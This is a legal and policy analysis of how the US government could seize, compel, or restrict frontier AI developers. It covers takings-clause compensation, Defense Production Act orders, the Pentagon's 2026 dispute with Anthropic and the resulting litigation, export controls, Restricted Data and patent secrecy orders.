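In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of three judges struck the law down. Judge Juan Torruella applied the Supreme Court's usual test for regulations, which considers the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. He found that the law failed all three parts. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), a database summary of the case, the court thought that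 the speculative public health gains did not justify the enormous cost of losing the secrets.

Judge Bruce Selya agreed only with the result, and lawyers describe his reasoning differently. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, writes that one of the two judges treated forced disclosure as wiping out the secret's whole value, which is a taking without any balancing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) wrote that Selya needed only one of the three factors. Torruella's reply fits the law firm's account better, because Torruella accuses Selya of reading *Monsanto* to make expectations decisive.

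The disagreement matters most to an AI developer when the government has a good reason for its order. A wartime order to publish model weights would probably be a taking under Selya's approach, whatever the reason for it. Torruella would have weighed the military need, which might be far more convincing than the health benefits of publishing a cigarette recipe.

xAI tried a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish general descriptions of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it threatened any actual secret, and by June, Musser reports, xAI had appealed.

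Musser also points out that the First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation. A federal seizure would be less vulnerable because an owner can claim compensation under the Tucker Act. The Supreme Court set aside an injunction Monsanto had won because the company could bring such a claim.

### Six months with one model

Suppose a developer releases a model that earns $1 billion a month for four months, after paying for staff and for computing at market prices. Freely available models then catch up, and its earnings fall to $100 million a month for another eight months before the developer retires it. Ignoring interest, the model earns $4.8 billion over its life.

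On the day of release, an agency takes possession of the 20,000-chip data centre for six months. The developer's loss depends on what else the agency does:

| What the agency does | Loss on the model | Rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the building while the developer serves its customers from elsewhere | None | $263 million | $263 million |
| Also copies the model for the Army's own use | A licence fee of, say, $150 million | $263 million | $413 million |
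| Also publishes the weights | $3.6 billion | $263 million | About $3.9 billion |
| Instead stops the developer from using the model anywhere for six months | $4.2 billion | $263 million | About $4.5 billion |

In the last case the developer gets its model back after six months with only $600 million of earnings left in it. The agency has had the model for half its life and taken seven-eighths of its value. Six months in an office building that will last another 20 years would use up 2.5 per cent of its life. A temporary taking of a frontier model can therefore cost its owner nearly as much as a permanent one. (Publishing the weights costs the developer a little less, because it can still sell the model in competition with free copies.)

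These prices are invented, and the result depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. Estimates of how far freely available models trail the best ones range from a few months to about a year. If the model earned $1 billion a month for 12 months before the same eight-month decline, six months of exclusive possession would take $6 billion out of $12.8 billion, slightly less than half.

The last case is also the least likely, because under section 18 an agency would have to take every site from which the developer could serve customers, or use another law. The first two are more realistic and would cost the government fairly little.

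None of the figures includes the next model, which the developer might have trained in the seized data centre. Losing six months of research could hurt the developer more than losing six months of sales. But a judge would probably refuse to value a model that did not yet exist, since *Kimball Laundry* requires solid evidence even for existing customers.

### Arguing over the price

The government would first argue that the developer's figures are speculative. Anthropic's share price gives a value for the whole company, but much of that value reflects investors' hopes for models it has not trained yet. A court would want evidence of what somebody would have paid to use one data centre, or one model, for six months. The developer's best evidence would be the prices it already charged, especially if it had licensed the same model to other companies.

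The government would also object to paying for demand that it had created itself. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a requisitioned tugboat could not claim the part of its market price that came from the government's urgent wartime need for tugs. That rule makes sense, since otherwise a worse emergency would raise the price the government had to pay. But it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. In a war, arms factories, hospitals and ordinary businesses might all want more computing, and somebody would have to work out how much of the higher price came from the government's demand.

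Similar reasoning could also help the developer. Courts normally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own plan, so if talk of a seizure halved the share price, the government could not base compensation on the lower price.

A third objection would be that the developer accepted the risk, since section 18 has been law since 1948 and anyone building a frontier model could have read it. That argument succeeded against Monsanto for the data it submitted after 1978. It is weaker here because section 18 itself promises compensation. Torruella also quoted a Supreme Court warning that if knowing about a law always defeated an owner's claim, a state could "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". Investors may not have considered the risk. Porcaro, who thinks the government could get control of Anthropic at a discount, notes that the company's long list of warnings may leave out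 a government seizure.

The government sometimes does not have to pay in an emergency, as Musser mentions. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the Army did not have to pay for oil terminals in Manila that it had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese, though it had paid for the fuel it used. If the same distinction between destroyed and used property held for AI, a developer might get nothing for weights that soldiers deleted to stop an enemy from stealing them, but the government would still have to pay for weights it ran.

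### Payment years later

The Army took the Kimball Laundry in 1942, and in 1949 the courts still hadn't settled the price. Pewee waited nearly eight years for its $2,241.26. Section 18 sets no timetable for compensation. The requisition power that Congress (1950) put in the Defense Production Act at least required the President to determine compensation promptly.

A developer could probably survive waiting for a few hundred million dollars in compensation. Waiting for several billion would be much harder, because the developer would still have to pay its computing suppliers, who would not accept a claim against the government as payment. A court would add interest, but that would not bring back researchers who had left in the meantime.

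The government can pay ordinary awards from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court judgments that needs no new vote in Congress. Nobody designed it to pay for a company worth about $2 trillion, as Anthropic is. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year in total. Even a six-month takeover of the entire company would cost $100 billion if a judge allowed a 10 per cent annual return on $2 trillion. Judges might well look for reasons to award less, and officials who expected this would have less reason to hesitate before seizing the company.

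The developer could not stop a lawful seizure by arguing that the government might never pay, because courts generally assume that the United States pays its debts. It would have a better chance arguing that section 18 did not authorise the seizure. But a takings claim normally requires that officials acted with legal authority, so a developer that won this argument might get its building back and then struggle to collect compensation for the months the government had held it. Its lawyers would probably ask for an injunction first, and for rent if the court refused.

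## Orders, secrecy laws and export controls as alternatives to possession

Much of the trouble with seizing an AI developer comes from having to take possession of its assets. The government can often avoid this by giving orders to the people who control them. It can make a company serve the armed forces before its other customers, stop it from sending a model abroad, or forbid anyone to disclose certain information. The laws that allow this mostly cover services, software or data expressly, so the argument about what counts as an "article" hardly arises.

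### Priority orders and allocations

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct what companies do with their own property. Its main provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4511, gives him three powers:

- **Priority.** He can require a company to perform a defence contract ahead of its other work.
- **Acceptance.** He can require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract in the first place.
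- **Allocation.** He can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

Priority orders are routine. Agencies rate them either DO or DX, and DX orders take precedence over DO orders, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Agencies already use priority orders to buy software, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, so one that put the Army ahead of other customers for Claude or ChatGPT would be fairly ordinary.

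The other two powers are much less familiar. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on the power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, although the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the government had not used allocation since the Cold War.

If a company disobeys an order, the government can prosecute it or ask a judge to order compliance, but the act does not let the government seize the company. Wilful disobedience carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, a much lighter penalty than section 18's. A company that breaks its other contracts because it obeyed an order owes those customers no damages.

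Title I also has gaps. Its priority power excludes employment contracts, so the President cannot use it to make a researcher work. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, or for one it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The weights of most frontier models fit that description, because developers sell access to the models and keep the files. But the department can override these exceptions.

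Title I of the Defense Production Act works best on compute, because the government can order cloud services from whoever owns the chips. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a more aggressive use, allocating chips only to developers that meet the government's safety requirements. This would let the government limit who trains large models without seizing any of them, but the institute considered it unprecedented and unlikely.

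Title VII of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report on their training runs, their safety tests, and who held the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected them. President Trump withdrew that order in January 2025, but the power remains. Such reports would help an agency plan a seizure, because it would learn which buildings held the files.

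### Whether the act is still in force

Congress has to keep renewing the act. In February 2026 it was due to expire that September, but by 18 September the date had moved to December (Phillips, 2026). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) also reported Trump's view that this act and existing national security laws already let him deal with threats from AI.

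On 22 October, Trump used the Defense Production Act's funding powers for oil production (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), well outside the military purchasing of 1950. Nine days earlier, Grabow (2026) had complained in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties were using the act to subsidise favoured industries.

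At the start of December the act was still in force but about to expire. Congress often attaches such extensions to funding bills, and government funding was due to run out after 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that the parties had not agreed on another stopgap.

If Title I lapsed, section 18 would become more important, as it did when the act expired in October 1990, while American forces were gathering in Saudi Arabia. Three months later, President George H. W. Bush filled the gap by delegating the power to place orders under section 18.

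### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act on Anthropic. The facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated nearly all of them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable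 enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. The department thought a supplier should have no say in lawful military operations.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

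These threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government carried out the first threat the next day. It never issued an order under the act, so no court has ruled on whether it could.

### The same model on new terms

Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, wrote the day after the meeting that the answer depended on whether the government wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions or wanted Anthropic to train Claude to behave differently.

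On the first demand, the government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product, because the weights and capabilities are unchanged. Lin's findings would support this argument, because she described the restrictions on military use as purely contractual and found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the President distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

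Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers Claude to no one without them. The regulations give this argument some support, because a company may reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". But Commerce can override this exception too.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has written about the act and AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government. He may be right, but allocation is a way to share out something scarce, and the department already had Claude. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which would make it harder to argue that national defence required Claude on these terms.

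### A retrained model

The second demand would be harder to justify, although the act lets the President require anyone he finds "capable" to accept a contract, and Anthropic is capable of training a model. Agencies including FEMA have read that provision to mean they can order things a company does not ordinarily make. In March 2020 Trump directed officials to use the act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never produced. But General Motors had already started work on them, so nobody tested the reading in court.

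James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees with the agencies. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, he argues that if Congress meant to require companies to supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine supports him. The government could answer that retraining is a development service, since the act's definition of "services" includes developing certain critical technology.

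The nearest comparison to an order to retrain a model is the order to Apple to write software for the FBI. The government's position would be stronger than it was then because the Defense Production Act expressly lets it compel companies. But an order to retrain would raise a First Amendment question that an order to a car company to make ventilators would not. If decisions about what a model will refuse are editorial choices, an order to change them might compel the developer to express something it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated some choices that platforms make about other people's posts as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that went, and it is unsettled whether the protection extends to training.

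Even a valid order might not produce a good model if Anthropic's staff were reluctant to train it. The demand for new contract terms is therefore much more useful than an order to train a model, provided the model will do what the government wants once the contract allows it.

Bullock expects a company that received such an order to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, because refusing risks prosecution. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change what companies agreed to. Several other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

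### The supply-chain designation

On the afternoon of 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the armed forces could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. On the morning of 4 March the official negotiating with Amodei was still sending him contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

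A designation closes a market to a developer without taking anything from it or getting the government a model. Anthropic depends on companies such as Amazon and Google that also sell to the armed forces. If Hegseth's broad ban had held, Amazon would have had to choose between its defence contracts and Anthropic, one of its largest customers. That ban might have done Anthropic more damage than seizing its offices.

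Anthropic sued in two courts because the statutes send challenges to different ones. According to Anthropic's Washington brief (2026), the California court provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that he did not think Claude was dangerous. By then the government had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and entered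 judgment for some of the agencies Anthropic had sued.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, and at the hearing in May two of the three judges seemed to doubt that they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On 25 September those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the government, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

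Section 4713 is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's ruling on the other statute.

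The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control of training and the possibility of future updates. On that reasoning almost any developer is a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The statute's text may well support this broad reading, but that reading leaves the choice of whom to exclude almost entirely to the Secretary.

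Katsas held that trained restrictions are part of a model's design, which would help a developer fight an order to retrain. On that view, a model without the restrictions looks like a different product, and the government would have to persuade a court that the Defense Production Act covers products a company does not make. Lin's finding that the contractual restrictions left the model unchanged helps the government with the milder demand that a developer supply its existing model without those contract terms.

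Lin's permanent injunction currently protects Anthropic from the first designation, but the second remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The second keeps Claude out of Defense Department work but is not a government-wide ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

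### Export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed worldwide restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans, until the department lifted the restrictions. Section 18 gives the government no comparable power.

The Commerce Department's general power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. The act covers software and technology as well as goods, and the regulations treat software and data as "items". Posting unpublished data on the internet can count as exporting it. The regulations still apply to American items after they leave the country, so they cover a copy of a model's weights in Frankfurt as well as one in Virginia.

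The department can sometimes impose a licence requirement on a particular export without publishing a new rule, by sending the company an "is informed" letter. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 over sales of the company's best chips to China.

The rules also count showing controlled source code or technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. This makes a worldwide restriction hard to apply only to foreigners, since a company with millions of users does not know their nationalities. Many of a developer's researchers are also foreign, and it might have to keep them away from a restricted model's code until it obtained licences for them.

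A developer's strongest argument against such a restriction is probably that people who use a model online do not receive it, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and only text comes back. In 2009 the department advised that the service of providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations. The government would reply that a model's answers can contain controlled technology, such as instructions for attacking a computer network. Some do, but a ban on all answers would cover far more than those.

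In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule covered transfers of the files, which is a much more natural use of export law than stopping online access.

The First Amendment might also help, but the cases are old and inconclusive. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, even by posting it on a website. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student, and called the licensing system an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit agreed that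 source code is protected expression. Weights would be a harder case because nobody reads them the way programmers read one another's code to learn from it.

Suing is also harder than it was for Anthropic in California. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary agency decisions. A developer would have to show that the restriction violated the Constitution or went beyond what the 2018 act allows.

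Export controls have two other limits. They generally do not cover published software, so they cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. They also only prohibit actions, so they could keep Fable 5 from every foreign customer but would not give the Army a copy.

Foreign governments may resist as well. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act to order companies to ignore the ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and a Dutch court told another American-owned company to fulfil its contract. Reagan lifted the ban in November. A developer's British subsidiary might receive similarly contradictory orders about the weights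 on its servers, though its dependence on American computing would give Washington more leverage than Reagan had.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 deals directly with information. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified.

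Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A developer's private weights do not meet that test, although an agency that had obtained its own copy could classify that copy. Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear information, needs no such connection to the government. Lawyers call it "born secret" because a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created Restricted Data even if no official has ever seen it.

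Unlike possession of a building, this restriction attaches to the information, so it covers every copy and everyone who has one, including staff who have left for a rival. Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to harm the United States can go to prison for life. Judges can also order people not to disclose it.

In 1979 the government sought a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to stop publication in advance, as the Supreme Court had confirmed in the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier. But Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that March, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government could contribute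 to nuclear war. In September a local newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article.

So no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work. The case also showed that an injunction achieves little once somebody else has the information.

A frontier model might contain Restricted Data if it could explain weapon design in useful detail. Developers have taken this possibility seriously, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for nuclear conversations. If the weights themselves were Restricted Data, anyone with access to them would need a clearance, ordinary cloud storage would be unlawful, and the developer could hardly keep offering the model to the public.

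A government lawyer would have trouble using the Atomic Energy Act to treat a model's weights as a nuclear secret. Nobody can point to the numbers in the weights that hold a bomb design, and the same weights also write tax advice and computer code. A judge would be more likely to require a better filter than to treat the whole file as secret. The Institute for Law & AI puts the act among its less promising tools for overseeing AI. Most of what makes a frontier model valuable has nothing to do with atomic weapons, and Congress has created no born-secret category for AI. Congress could create one, which would suit weights better than anything in section 18, but it would probably face the constitutional challenge that the *Progressive* case left unresolved.

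### Inventions the government keeps secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only when somebody applies for a patent. It works like this:

1. The Patent Office shows an application to defence agencies if its disclosure might harm national security.
2. If an agency concludes that it would, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
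3. The order lasts up to a year, and the Patent Office can renew it for as long as the agency considers it necessary. In wartime it lasts until a year after the fighting ends.
4. The inventor can claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, an inventor who violates a secrecy order can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. The act also requires inventors to get permission before filing a foreign patent application on an invention made in the United States, or to wait six months. About 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years, many of them on inventions the government funded.

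Agencies sometimes impose secrecy orders on the wrong inventions. In 1978 the Patent Office put one on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and another on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had developed in Seattle. Both men complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

The act has an obvious gap for AI developers, because nobody has to apply for a patent. If a company keeps its training methods as trade secrets, the Patent Office has no application to put under an order. (Atomic inventions are again an exception, since people who make them must report them to the government or apply for a patent within 180 days.) The act would matter mostly to a developer that files many patent applications, as Google does, and even then an order would cover the method in the application, not the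 model trained with it.

### Which tool reaches which asset

None of these laws can make a researcher stay. But the Defense Production Act makes it easier for agencies to hire quickly at higher pay and lets them keep a reserve of executives for emergencies, so the government could compete for researchers who left.

| Asset | Priority order or allocation | Export controls | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy order |
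|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Good for use of a model already on sale; doubtful for the files or a retrained model | Good for keeping unpublished files in the country; doubtful for stopping online use | Only if they contain nuclear secrets, which is hard to show | None |
| Source code | Doubtful, because developers seldom sell it | Good, subject to the First Amendment | Only for nuclear work | Covers a method in a patent application, not private code |
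| Staff | None, because it excludes employment contracts | Can keep foreign staff away from controlled code | Can forbid them to disclose, even after they leave | Can forbid inventors to disclose |
| Compute | Good, whoever owns the chips | Good for chips going abroad | None | None |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Poor, because the rules apply to transactions in the United States | Good on paper, but the local government may object | Poor | Can delay foreign patent filings |
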